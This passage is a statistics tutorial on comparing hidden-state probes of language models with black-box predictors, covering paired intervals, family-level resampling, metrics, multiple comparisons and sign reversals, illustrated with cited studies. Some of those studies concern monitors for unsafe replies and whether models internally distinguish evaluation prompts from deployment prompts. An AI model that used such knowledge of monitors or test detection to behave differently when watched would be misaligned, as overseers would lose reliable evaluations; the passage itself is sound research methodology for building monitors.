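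2. Train both predictors on the training families.
3. Choose the layer, the other settings and the main comparator on the validation families.
4. Score both predictors once, on the same test cases and with the same metric.
5. Subtract the scores and compute an interval for the difference, treating the family as the unit.

### What a leaky split can change

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of dividing families between training and validation data. They sampled about four attempts at each of 35,854 mathematics problems from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and trained a probe to predict whether an attempt's final answer was correct. Their main analysis kept all attempts at a problem on the same side of the split. For comparison, they also split by attempt, which left 97.6% of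 validation attempts sharing a problem with a training attempt.

The leak barely raised the probe's AUROC, from 0.814 to 0.817 for the smaller model and from 0.809 to 0.817 for the larger, but it had more effect on another finding. The researchers restarted the model from successive points in each wrong attempt to separate attempts that one step had made unrecoverable from those that the model could still have rescued. The smaller model's probe rated the unrecoverable attempts as probably correct more often than the rescuable ones. After controls, the gap was 3.7 percentage points with the split by problem and 8.5 with the leaky split by attempt. The researchers had decided in advance to count only a gap above 8 points, so the leaky split would have reversed their conclusion.

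### A paired interval for 400 decisions

Suppose a probe and an observer each predict the same 400 decisions.

| | Observer right | Observer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 268 | 44 |
| Probe wrong | 28 | 60 |

The probe is right on 312 decisions (78%) and the observer on 296 (74%), so the advantage is 4 points. Only the 72 cases on which exactly one predictor is right contribute to it. Let d be 1 when only the probe is right, −1 when only the observer is right, and 0 otherwise. Then

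Δ = (44 − 28) / 400 = 0.04,

Var(d) = (44 + 28) / 400 − 0.04² = 0.178,

standard error = √(0.178 / 400) = 0.021.

The 95% interval is 4 ± 1.96 × 2.1 points, or about −0.1 to 8.1.

If the researcher treated the two accuracies as results from separate samples, the standard error would be 3.0 points and the interval would be −1.9 to 9.9. This would be a mistake because the predictors are often right on the same easy cases. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is wrong for the same reason.

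AUROC depends on comparisons between cases, so it has no difference d for each case. The researcher can instead bootstrap the difference by drawing test families at random with replacement, computing both AUROCs on the drawn cases, and subtracting one from the other. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the 95% interval.

### When the cases come in families

Now suppose that the 400 decisions form 40 families of ten, such as ten wordings of each of 40 problems. If the probe beats the observer on one wording, it will tend to do so on the others. The intraclass correlation ρ is the correlation between the values of d for two cases in the same family. With m cases per family, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For ρ = 0.2 this gives

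2.1 × √(1 + 9 × 0.2) = 3.5 points,

and the interval widens to about −2.9 to 10.9. The 400 decisions are worth about 143 independent ones.

Adding more wordings of each problem reduces the standard error very little. With 100 wordings per problem, or 4,000 decisions in all, it would still be about 3.0 points, close to the minimum for 40 problems. The researcher would need about 245 problems with ten wordings each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 4 points.

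The relevant correlation, ρ, is between the differences, d. If a problem is hard for both predictors, much of that shared difficulty cancels in the subtraction, so ρ can be small even when accuracy varies greatly from family to family.

### Repeated splits do not add cases

Subhnil and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish two kinds of failed problem, using one wrong attempt at each problem. On some problems the model had almost no chance from the start, and on others a single step had ruined a recoverable attempt. The classifier used transcoder activations, which re-encode the input to part of a layer as a much larger set of mostly inactive features. They compared it with the strongest of twelve predictors that used the texts, lengths and counts, or output log-probabilities. They required the classifier to lead by at least 0.05 AUROC, with an interval for the difference that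 excluded zero.

They ran five-fold cross-validation six times with different splits. The table gives the classifier's lead and its 95% interval each time.

| Repetition | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 (0.004 to 0.069) | 0.058 (0.047 to 0.070) |
| 2 | 0.056 (0.028 to 0.085) | 0.055 (0.043 to 0.067) |
| 3 | 0.051 (0.022 to 0.081) | 0.054 (0.041 to 0.067) |
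| 4 | 0.049 (0.019 to 0.079) | 0.055 (0.043 to 0.068) |
| 5 | 0.046 (0.016 to 0.080) | 0.051 (0.038 to 0.064) |
| 6 | 0.055 (0.022 to 0.088) | 0.057 (0.044 to 0.069) |

The mean leads were 0.049 for the smaller model and 0.055 for the larger, so only the larger model passed. For the smaller model, the six estimates have a standard deviation of 0.007, while each estimate's interval extends about 0.03 on either side. The repetitions reuse the same 1,722 problems, so their spread measures how much the result depends on the split, but not how much it would change with new problems. Treating them as six independent experiments would give a standard error of 0.003, about a fifth of the correct value.

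The two results are also closer than the labels "pass" and "fail" suggest. All twelve intervals for the lead contain 0.05, so none shows that the true lead is at least that large. Reordering the input rows alone changed one baseline's AUROC by about 0.01. Subhnil and colleagues therefore don't claim a difference between the two models. The lead also depends on the re-encoding, because the same classifier scored below the strongest baseline for both models when it read the hidden states directly.

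Retraining a probe with a new random seed doesn't add test cases either. Another of their probes was meant to identify the step that ruined an attempt. In all ten training runs, it scored below a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the way through, but every run used the same 2,289 test attempts. Under the better of two training settings, the average difference was −0.006, with an interval from −0.026 to 0.014, which includes zero.

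### Which metric to use

AUROC suits questions about ranking because it doesn't depend on a threshold or on how common positive cases are. For a monitor that can raise only a few alarms, only the top of the ranking matters, so the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is a better measure. The researcher sets the threshold on validation data, for instance so that 10% of negative cases trigger an alarm, and then reports the share of positive cases caught and the false-alarm rate, both on test data.

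The same gap can look small in AUROC and larger in the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) compares an ordinary probe for unsafe replies with one that reads how far each hidden state lies from a set of reference examples. On one dataset, their AUROCs were 0.965 and 0.949, respectively, and at a 10% false-alarm rate they caught 86% and 82% of unsafe replies. Detection rates are noisy when positive cases are rare. These test sets had 200 prompts each, and the models gave unsafe replies to between 2% and 12% of prompts, so a test set might contain as few as four positives, each of which would change the detection rate by 25 percentage points.

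Log loss is appropriate when the probabilities themselves matter, or when the researcher wants to express information in bits. It heavily penalises confident mistakes, so a prompted judge that reports rough probabilities may score worse than a probe for that reason alone. The researcher should therefore recalibrate both predictors on validation data before comparing them.

Calibration measures whether cases given a 70% probability turn out positive about 70% of the time. It matters to anyone who acts on the stated probability, but it can't replace the other metrics, because a predictor that gives every case the overall frequency is perfectly calibrated yet can't distinguish one case from another. Good overall calibration can also hide large errors in a subgroup. The correctness probe of Subhnil and colleagues had an average calibration error of only 0.024 for the larger model. Yet it gave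 a better-than-even chance of being right to 81% of the attempts ruined by one step and 47% of the failures that were still recoverable. Wrong attempts made up about 17% of the data, so these errors barely affected the overall figure.

### Scores on different scales

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, examined whether 11 models distinguish prompts used to test a model from prompts sent in real use. For each layer, Manek derived a probe direction from 203 synthetic pairs of labelled prompts, then scored it on 400 other items, half of each kind. For the black-box measure, the same model read each item and answered "evaluation" or "deployment". These are the results for five of the models:

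| Model | Highest probe AUROC of any layer | Accuracy of the model's answers | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.475 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.615 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.770 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.507 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.508 | 60% |

Manek concludes that the probes' signals are consistently stronger than what the models express, although Gemma 2 2B is an exception. The difference of 0.317 between the columns for Qwen 2.5 3B isn't a probe advantage.

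The probe's AUROC uses graded scores, while the black-box accuracy uses the model's one-word answers. When the two classes are equally common, this accuracy equals the AUROC we would get by scoring each answer as 1 or 0. The black-box column therefore omits the model's confidence in its forecasts. Qwen 2.5 3B might say "evaluation" almost every time, and so score about 0.5, while still giving that word a higher probability on the real evaluation items. The logit margin between the two words would reveal such a ranking.

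Reducing the probe's outputs to one-word answers would lower its AUROC too. If those outputs are normally distributed with equal spread in the two classes, an AUROC of 0.756 corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.69 at the best threshold. Gemma 2 2B's lead over its probe would then grow from 0.014 to about 0.08.

The comparison also favours the probe in other ways. Manek chose the probe's best layer using the same 400 items used for scoring. The probe had labelled pairs, while the model had a single fixed prompt and no examples. Manek also built the probe from answer tokens but scored it on an average over the prompt's tokens, so the direction of its score has no fixed meaning. Its AUROC shows that the two kinds of prompt are separable, whereas the model had to identify which kind each prompt was.

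For a fair test, the researcher would use one set of labelled items, separate from the test items, to choose the layer and the direction of the score and to tune the observer. The researcher would then use the logit margin as the observer's score and bootstrap the difference in AUROC. Even then, the label would describe the prompt, not a later decision by the model.

### Refusals and other missing cases

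Llama 3.2 1B gave usable answers on 240 of the 400 items, and about 122 were right. Its accuracy on all 400 would range from 30.5% if the 160 missing answers all counted as wrong to 70.5% if they all counted as right. The reported accuracy of 0.508 covers only the items on which the model followed the format, while the probe's AUROC covers all 400.

Judge models create the same problem when they refuse to answer. Suppose that 20 of the observer's errors on the 400 decisions were refusals, and that the probe was right on 15 of those 20. Most of the result then depends on how the refusals are handled.

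| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Probe accuracy | Observer accuracy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 78.0% | 74.0% | 4.0 points |
| Replace each with a coin toss | 78.0% | 76.5% | 1.5 points |
| Drop the cases for both predictors | 78.2% | 77.9% | 0.3 points |

A live system still needs a prediction when its judge refuses to give one, so the fairest practical comparison scores whatever fallback the system would use. If researchers drop the refused cases instead, they compare the predictors only on cases the judge answers. Each case must be dropped for every predictor, or the comparison is no longer paired. Researchers should choose how to handle refusals before seeing the scores and report how many there were.

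Sometimes a test set has no positive cases. OLMo-3 gave unsafe replies to about 1% of prompts, and one of the test sets that Bakker and Louizos used for it contained no unsafe replies. AUROC is undefined without both positive and negative cases, so they left that set out of the average and disclosed the omission. The other test sets for this model must also have had very few positives. Reports should give the number of positives alongside every AUROC score.

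### Estimating what hidden states add

Conditional probing, described earlier, estimates incremental value by feeding the whole hidden state to the combined predictor. When the hidden state has thousands of coordinates and there are few labels, it is often easier to add only the probe's score.

1. Divide the training families into five parts. Train the probe on four parts and score the fifth, until every training case has a score from a probe that never saw its family.
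2. Fit the best black-box model on its own features, then refit it with the probe's score as one more feature.
3. Retrain the probe on all the training families, score the test cases, and compute a paired interval for the difference between the two fitted models.

Without the first step, the probe's scores on the training data are unrealistically good. The combined model then gives them too much weight, and the measured gain can be too small or even negative.

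Subhnil and colleagues estimated this gain for their correctness probe. Their black-box predictor used eleven features of the attempt's text, such as how often the language model checked or backtracked and where the final answer appeared.

| | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Text features | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Probe minus text features | 0.035 (0.032 to 0.039) | 0.036 (0.032 to 0.040) |
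| Gain from adding the probe's score to the text features | 0.037 (0.034 to 0.040) | 0.041 (0.037 to 0.045) |

The combined models therefore reach about 0.815 and 0.813, hardly more than the probe alone. For this target, the probe's score seems to contain nearly all the useful information in the eleven features. But those features are crude, and the probe might add less to the predictions of a language model that read the whole attempt.

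The table of 400 decisions can't give the incremental value, because it records verdicts rather than graded scores. It does show that there is something to gain, since a rule that always picked the right verdict when the two predictors disagreed would be correct on 340 decisions, or 85%. The three steps measure whether a real model can learn when to trust each predictor.

### Chance when both members of a pair must be right

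Some designs, including Sion's symbolic worlds, give credit only when a predictor gets both members of a matched pair right. Chance then depends on how the two guesses are related. Let the right answers be A for the first member and B for the second. Suppose that the predictor can't tell which member is which, so it is as likely to answer A then B as B then A. Only the first of these earns credit, and so

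P(both right) = ½ P(the two guesses differ).

| Way of guessing | How often the guesses differ | Both right | Accuracy on single cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| An independent fair coin toss for each | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always one A and one B, in random order | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A pair score of 0.4 is therefore well above chance for a predictor that guesses each answer independently at random, but below chance for one that always gives two different answers. Swapping two lines of the prompt may shift a probe's output in an arbitrary direction, so that its two answers usually differ, while an observer that overlooks the swap gives the same answer twice. The probe could then lead the observer by up to 0.5 even if its output carried no information about which answer is right.

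The researcher can avoid the problem by measuring accuracy on single cases and treating the two members of each pair as a family. If the pair score is important, the researcher can estimate each predictor's chance level by keeping its guesses fixed and swapping the right answers in a random half of the pairs.

### Many layers and many tasks

If a researcher chooses one layer on validation data and tests it once, the confidence interval needs no correction for the layers not chosen. It does need correction if the researcher tests many layers or tasks and highlights the ones that succeeded. With 20 independent tests and no true advantage in any of them, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

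The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. For 20 tests, each interval extends 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. In the example with 400 independent decisions, a lead would have to exceed 6.4 points. The correction is stricter than necessary for neighbouring layers, because their results tend to rise and fall together.

A randomisation test can account for the comparison being made at many layers. Each round swaps the probe's results with the observer's for each family with probability one half, using the same swap at every layer. It then recomputes the difference at each layer and records the largest. After a few thousand rounds, the probe's actual lead at a layer counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

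Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion even when there are only two tests. Subhnil and colleagues averaged the predictions of their five step-finding probes, and the average beat the fixed-fraction rule by 0.026 (0.002 to 0.050) under one training setting and by 0.017 (−0.007 to 0.040) under the other. The first interval barely excludes zero, and a Bonferroni correction for the two settings would widen it to include zero.

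### Positive controls, shuffled labels and inconclusive results

A probe may fail because the hidden states lack the information or because something in the experiment is broken. A positive control tests the second possibility by adding a signal that a working probe should detect. The researcher adds a small fixed vector to the hidden states of a random half of the runs, at the layer and token the probe is supposed to read, and trains the probe to classify which half each run belongs to. Repeating this with weaker vectors shows how faint a signal the experiment can detect. The black-box predictor needs its own control, such as a phrase in the text that determines an artificial label.

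Such a control might have caught an error that Subhnil and colleagues report. Their software padded shorter attempts on the left to process several together, but it didn't shift the recorded token positions to match. The probes therefore read tokens up to 512 places too early, and for about half of the attempts, the state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step. A vector planted at the intended token couldn't have been detected from most of those earlier positions. They didn't rescore their results with the correct positions, so their failure to find the ruinous step applies only to the states they stored.

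Shuffling the labels checks for the opposite fault, an inflated score. The researcher randomly reassigns the training and validation labels, repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and scores the probe on the real test labels. The AUROC should average 0.5 over many shuffles. The researcher can also check for leakage from families split across the sets by giving each family one random label in all three. If families are split, the average will rise above 0.5 because the probe can learn a family's label in training and apply it to the test set. Both tests check only whether the probe's own score is inflated, not whether it beats an observer's.

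When the controls pass and the interval includes zero, the result still rules out values outside the interval. In the example with 40 families, the data are hard to reconcile with a probe lead above 11 points or an observer lead above 3. They don't show that the predictors are equally good, which would require the whole interval to lie inside a margin fixed in advance, such as 5 points either way. The entropy comparison in *Confidence Without Cause*, whose interval also included zero, is inconclusive in the same sense.

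The correctness probe leads the text features by 0.035, and the interval for this difference lies entirely between zero and the margin of 0.05. This is good evidence that the probe has an advantage and that the advantage is small. If a positive control fails, however, the experiment cannot support any conclusion about the hidden states, no matter how narrow the interval is.

### Agreement case by case

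Two runs of a probe can have nearly the same accuracy but disagree on many individual cases. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, showed this with probes for sentiment and spam on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri kept the probe and the prompts fixed and changed only the batch size or the numerical precision, both of which affect how the hidden states are rounded.

| Where the probe reads | Change in accuracy | Verdicts that changed | Changed, same generated text | Changed, different generated text |
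|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.04 points | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.18 points | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 0.23 points | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 0.31 points | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At the twentieth token, nine times as many verdicts changed as the accuracy figures suggest. The changes mostly cancelled out, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other, and AUROC moved by only 0.0005. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.941. Khatri recommends that evaluations of such probes report agreement on individual examples rather than overall accuracy. (Each row of the table pools 488,070 evaluations, but they come from just 1,870 test messages, so the percentages are less precise than the larger number implies.)

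Nearly all the instability came from the generated text. In a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts. By the twentieth token, 25% of the runs differed, even though the models always picked the most probable token. With 32-bit numbers, no token changed. A researcher who records decisions in one run and collects hidden states in another can therefore attach labels to the wrong text. A choice between two options may be steadier than free text, but rerunning a sample of prompts will show how often the target decision changes.

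### A different prompt

An interval computed from one prompt template covers the uncertainty from drawing new cases, but not the uncertainty from rewording the template. Bakker and Louizos used six sets of trivia questions to test how much the wording matters. They trained probes with their standard prompt and applied them, unchanged, to hidden states from a shorter prompt that contained only the question, the options and "Answer:".

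The effect depended on what the probe predicted. For ordinary probes that predicted the correct option, AUROC fell by 0.111 on average, and the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate fell by 23.7 points. For probes that predicted the option the model would choose, most changes in AUROC were within a few hundredths. These probes had scored at least 0.995 under the standard prompt, which is unsurprising because the output probabilities at the last token before the answer already give the choice. For probes transferred from other models, AUROC fell by only about 0.011 when predicting the correct option. Bakker and Louizos tentatively suggest that the strongest probes for a single model rely partly on features tied to one style of prompt.

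They had no text observer, so these falls in the probe's score aren't changes in Δ. An observer given the question and the options would get the same input under either prompt, so its score might stay the same while the probe's dropped. A fall of 0.111 on the correct-option task would be enough to turn a modest probe advantage into a deficit. Researchers can test for this by scoring both predictors under several templates and reporting Δ for each. Three templates are too few to estimate the variation between prompts well, however many questions each one contains.

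## Reporting results that change sign

Changing the prompt template, or many other parts of a comparison, can turn a modest probe advantage into a deficit. A sign reversal occurs when the probe advantage, Δ, is positive under one condition and negative under another. Before reporting a reversal, a researcher needs to know what changed between the two results and whether the true advantages have opposite signs or only the estimates do.

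### What changed between the two results

| What changed | What a real reversal implies for the claim |
|---|---|
| Comparator | The probe beats one observer and loses to another, so the claim must name the observer |
| Cut-off | The advantage belongs to one stage of the run, and text or hidden states catch up at another |
| Access regime | The advantage depends on what each predictor sees or trains on |
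| Task | The result covers one kind of decision and may not carry over to others |
| Subset | Each predictor is better on some cases, so combining them may beat both |
| Metric | The predictors are good at different things, such as ranking cases and giving verdicts at a threshold |

Several of these resemble earlier results. In the story experiment, the probe's lead over text embeddings faded as the predicted event got further from the cut-off. In Pando, whether the interpretability tool did better than the elicited explanation depended on whether the explanation was faithful. A self-probe can also do worse than a peer probe on the full set of questions but better on the subset where the two models disagree.

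A probe's advantage over a black-box predictor can change sign with the comparator or metric, even on a single set of predictions, without contradiction. Other sign changes usually involve different cases, hidden states or training, so the researcher has to show that the advantage itself differs.

Suppose a probe beats word counts at predicting tool calls but loses to a language model at predicting refusals. Both the task and the comparator changed, so these results can't show which one explains the reversal. Testing the probe against both word counts and the language model on each task would separate the two effects.

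### Artefacts that look like reversals

Simple coding errors can flip a sign. In this example, the probe's true AUROC is 0.70 and the observer's is 0.62.

| Error in one condition | Probe | Observer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| The probe's score points the wrong way | 0.30 | 0.62 | −0.32 |
| Positive and negative test labels swapped | 0.30 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Subtraction in the wrong order | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.08 |

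Scores well below 0.5 can indicate either of the first two errors. Reversed subtraction doesn't affect either score, so a reader can catch it only if the report gives both scores alongside Δ. A score below 0.5 can also be real, for instance when a predictor has learned a pattern that reverses in new data. The researcher should therefore set each score's direction using training or validation data and not flip it after seeing the test result.

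A result can also change sign because the conditions use different cases, for instance if dropping a judge model's refusals removes the hard questions from only one condition. Both conditions should use the same cases where possible.

The most common cause of a spurious sign change is probably noise around zero. If the true advantage is zero in six independent conditions, the estimates will include both signs about 97% of the time. If the true advantage is 1 point in all six, with a standard error of 2.5 points in each, this still happens about 92% of the time. A mix of positive and negative estimates is therefore not evidence of a reversal by itself.

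### Plus six and minus three

Suppose a probe and a text classifier each predict whether a model will call a tool. On 400 prompts that offer one tool, the probe's accuracy is 6 points higher than the classifier's. On 400 different prompts that offer several tools, it is 3 points lower. Each difference has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the cases are independent.

The 95% interval for the probe's advantage is 1.1 to 10.9 with one tool and −7.9 to 1.9 with several. Only the first interval excludes zero, but that doesn't test whether the two conditions differ. If the second estimate had been +3 instead of −3, its interval would still have included zero, but the conditions would have differed by only 3 points, which is less than one standard error of that difference.

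An interaction test compares the two advantages directly:

z = (Δ₁ − Δ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) = (6 − (−3)) / √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 9 / 3.54 = 2.5.

The 95% interval for the 9-point difference is 2.1 to 15.9, which is good evidence that the advantage depends on the number of tools. If both conditions had used the same prompts, the two estimates would probably be correlated and this standard error would be wrong. The researcher would then bootstrap the difference between the advantages by resampling prompts, keeping each prompt's results from both conditions together.

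With equal weights, the average advantage is 1.5 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 5.0. Reporting only this figure would suggest that the two predictors are about equally good, which describes neither estimate well. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. It would be 3.75 points if three-quarters of the prompts offered one tool, and zero if one-third did. Someone choosing a monitor needs the separate results and the average for their own mix.

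### A test for opposite effects

The interaction test shows that the advantages differ, but not that they have opposite signs, since true advantages of 7 and 0 points would also differ. The second interval includes zero and small positive values, so the data suggest a reversal but don't establish one.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a treatment seems to help some patients and harm others. Gail and Simon published a test for it in 1985, in *Testing for Qualitative Interactions between Treatment Effects and Patient Subsets*. They distinguish a crossover interaction, in which the effect changes direction, from one in which only its size changes. For independent conditions with estimates Δᵢ and standard errors sᵢ, the test adds up the evidence on each side of zero:

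Q⁺ = Σ (Δᵢ / sᵢ)² over the positive estimates,

Q⁻ = Σ (Δᵢ / sᵢ)² over the negative estimates,

Q = min(Q⁺, Q⁻).

Taking the smaller sum means that strong evidence on one side can't make up for weak evidence on the other. With K conditions, the p-value is

p = Σ C(K − 1, h) (½)^(K−1) P(χ²_h > Q), summed over h from 1 to K − 1,

where C(K − 1, h) is a binomial coefficient and χ²_h is a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom.

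In the example, Q⁺ = (6/2.5)² = 5.76 and Q⁻ = (−3/2.5)² = 1.44, so Q is 1.44. For two conditions, the p-value is half the probability that χ²₁ exceeds Q, or 0.115 here. Q would have to exceed 2.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test doesn't establish a reversal.

With only two conditions, this is the same as a one-sided test of the weaker result, because a false reversal is most likely when one true advantage is far from zero and the other is exactly zero. The first estimate will then almost certainly have the right sign, so the chance of a false reversal depends on the second estimate.

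The researcher therefore needs more data in the second condition. If the estimate stayed at −3, it would reach the threshold with about 1.9 times the current number of cases. If the true deficit is 3 points, an 80% chance of reaching the threshold would require about 4.3 times the current number.

Held's R function *gailSimon* computes the p-value of the Gail-Simon test from a list of estimates and standard errors, so a researcher can give it paired differences. The version in SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* uses differences between two rows of a table. Entering the probe and the observer as separate rows would ignore that they predicted the same cases.

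### The probability of a wrong sign

A small study can also get the sign wrong in a condition that looks significant. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type S error, with S for sign. Its probability is the chance that an estimate points in the wrong direction, given that it is statistically significant. For an assumed true advantage D above zero and a standard error s,

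P(wrong sign | significant) = Φ(−1.96 − D/s) / [Φ(−1.96 − D/s) + 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. D has to come from outside the study, for instance from similar experiments, because a significant estimate from a noisy study tends to be too large. Gelman and Carlin call the average factor of exaggeration the Type M error, with M for magnitude.

With a standard error of 2.5 points, repeated studies would give these results:

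| Assumed true advantage | Chance of a significant estimate | Wrong sign among significant estimates | Average size of significant estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7% | 13% | 5.9 points |
| 2 points | 13% | 2% | 6.1 points |
| 4 points | 36% | below 0.1% | 6.6 points |

Many reported probe advantages are only a few points, so a true advantage of 2 points is plausible. In that case, the first estimate of 6 points very probably has the right sign but is about three times too large. With this design, only estimates larger than 4.9 points in either direction can reach significance, so significant estimates are typically around 6 points in size, almost regardless of the true advantage.

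This probability doesn't strictly apply to the second condition, because the estimate of −3 isn't significant. But an estimate in this condition would be negative 34% of the time if the true advantage were 1 point, and 21% of the time if it were 2 points. A negative estimate here is therefore weak evidence of a true deficit.

In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) says he wouldn't typically use these tools himself, because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance. A Bayesian calculation avoids that kind of summary. Suppose that, before the study, the researcher expects true advantages to be spread around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, independently in each condition. After the data, the first advantage is positive with probability 97% and the second is negative with probability 82%, so the probability that both are true is about 79%, up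 from 25% before the study. A researcher who expected the two conditions to behave alike would arrive at a lower probability.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these errors don't help in designing or interpreting a study, and recommends testing against a minimum effect instead. If an advantage below 2 points would be too small to matter, the first estimate is (6 − 2)/2.5 = 1.6 standard errors above the minimum, for a one-sided p-value of 0.055. This test is more useful than the wrong-sign calculation for deciding whether to install a probe, which depends on the size of the advantage, but less useful for judging a published reversal, because that claim is about direction.

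### Probes and the verdicts of language-model judges

Researchers often use a language model as a judge to pick the better of two answers. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) compared such verdicts with probes on the judges' hidden states. The target was human annotators' preferences rather than a later decision by the model, and the judge's own output served as the observer.

One comparison covered six judges on four benchmarks, or 24 judge-benchmark pairs. Answer length predicts human preference well on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, which Mukherjee and Sitaram call confounded, and much less well on JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, the clean benchmarks. The probe used 256 human labels. The comparators included a majority vote over five verdicts and an instruction telling the judge to ignore length and position.

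The probe's paired advantage was 0.17 to 0.21 on the 12 confounded cells, depending on the comparator, and −0.05 to −0.01 on the 12 clean ones. Over all 24 cells, it led the judge with the special instruction by 0.065. Its lead over that judge was 0.17 on the confounded cells, which implies that it trailed by about 0.04 on the clean ones, so the overall lead doesn't describe either group.

There is strong evidence that the advantage differs between benchmarks. In a larger comparison of 50 judges on eight benchmarks, Mukherjee and Sitaram used the accuracy of a classifier that saw only answer length as their measure of confounding. The probe's gain over the judge's raw verdict rose by 0.53 for each unit of this accuracy (95% interval 0.46 to 0.59). The gain would therefore be about 0.21 larger on a benchmark where length alone is 90% accurate than on one where it is 50% accurate.

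The evidence for a reversal is much weaker. The study gives no interval for the clean cells, so the Gail and Simon test can't be run. If we treat the two groups as two conditions, the deficit of 0.04 would need a standard error below about 0.024 to pass the test. The sign also isn't stable. With six judges, the probe trailed by 0.03 on Chatbot Arena, but with 50 judges it led by 0.01 over verdicts averaged across both answer orders. The intervals the study does report come from resampling judges or model families. Because every judge saw the same questions, these intervals don't cover the uncertainty from drawing new questions.

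The best hint of a real deficit comes from a different measure, which rewards a predictor for being right on the cases where it is most confident. On HH-RLHF, where length predicts no better than chance, the probe's confidence was less useful than the judge's own for 78% of the 50 judges. These are not 50 independent results, because the judges come from 21 model families and share the questions. On Chatbot Arena, the sign of the difference on the same measure depends on how the results are summarized. The probe led by 0.004 on average but was ahead for only 32% of the judges.

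#### A clearer reversal by comparator

The length classifier is also a black-box predictor, and including it changes the comparison. The table gives accuracies averaged over 50 judges, with verdicts averaged over both answer orders.

| Benchmark | Probe | Verdict | Length only | Probe minus verdict | Probe minus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.840 | 0.684 | 0.96 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
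| LLMBar | 0.758 | 0.456 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.623 | 0.616 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| JudgeBench | 0.540 | 0.545 | 0.52 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The probe's lead over the verdicts is largest on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, the two benchmarks where it loses to the length classifier. A second probe, which reads the hidden states more fully, beat the length classifier on LLMBar with a score of 0.846, but not on RewardBench 2, where it scored 0.907 and the length classifier scored 0.96.

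Mukherjee and Sitaram point out that a length rule would make a poor judge, because it needs labels from the benchmark and fails where length isn't predictive. When they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features from the fuller probe, it still scored 0.686 on LLMBar, against 0.507 with shuffled labels, so the hidden states contain information about human preferences that these features don't. But the large lead on confounded benchmarks doesn't show a general advantage over black-box prediction, since a one-feature text classifier trained on labels closes or reverses most of it.

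Training labels also explain part of the probe's lead. The verdicts on LLMBar score below chance, so an observer that learned from labelled cases to reverse them would score 0.544 and cut the lead from 0.30 to about 0.21. The probe's labels matter too. On RewardBench 2, a probe trained on other judges and applied to a new one scored 0.03 below that judge's own verdict. The sign of the comparison therefore changed with the access regime, though this result again has no interval.

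The study also reports that probes had no advantage on two benchmarks where a judge scores one answer at a time. Mukherjee and Sitaram predicted this, because there is no second answer whose length could mislead the judge. But the result only weakly supports their explanation, because both methods failed on these benchmarks and would have tied whether or not the explanation is right. Correlations with the human scores were close to zero for both the judges (−0.006 and 0.013) and the probes (0.017 and −0.053).

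### Obscure questions and refusals

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports a reversal within one model. When Qwen3-1.7B can't answer a factual question, it either refuses or confabulates (gives a confident wrong answer). Kazei trained probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token, before any output, and compared the best layer with the strongest of four text baselines. The first baseline used word counts. The second used simple features of the question, such as its length and any year it mentions. The third used those features plus the topic, and the fourth used all of this plus an annotator's difficulty category.

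The probe beat the black-box predictor by 2.4 percentage points at predicting correct answers to all questions, but trailed it by 2.5 points on the obscure ones. Those questions covered facts that were probably in the training data but that Kazei expected the model to miss. The probe led by 7.4 points at telling refusals from confabulations, the only one of these targets that is a choice by the model in the usual sense.

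Part of the first reversal comes from a change of comparator. The strongest baseline for all questions used the difficulty category, which is the same for every obscure question and so useless among them. There, the simple question features were strongest. Holding the comparator fixed gives a different view:

| Target | Questions | Lead over word counts | Lead over question features | Lead over strongest baseline |
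|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all questions | 784 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Correct answer, obscure questions | 153 | 5.3 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or confabulation | 549 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 7.4 |

Against word counts, the lead hardly changes on obscure questions.

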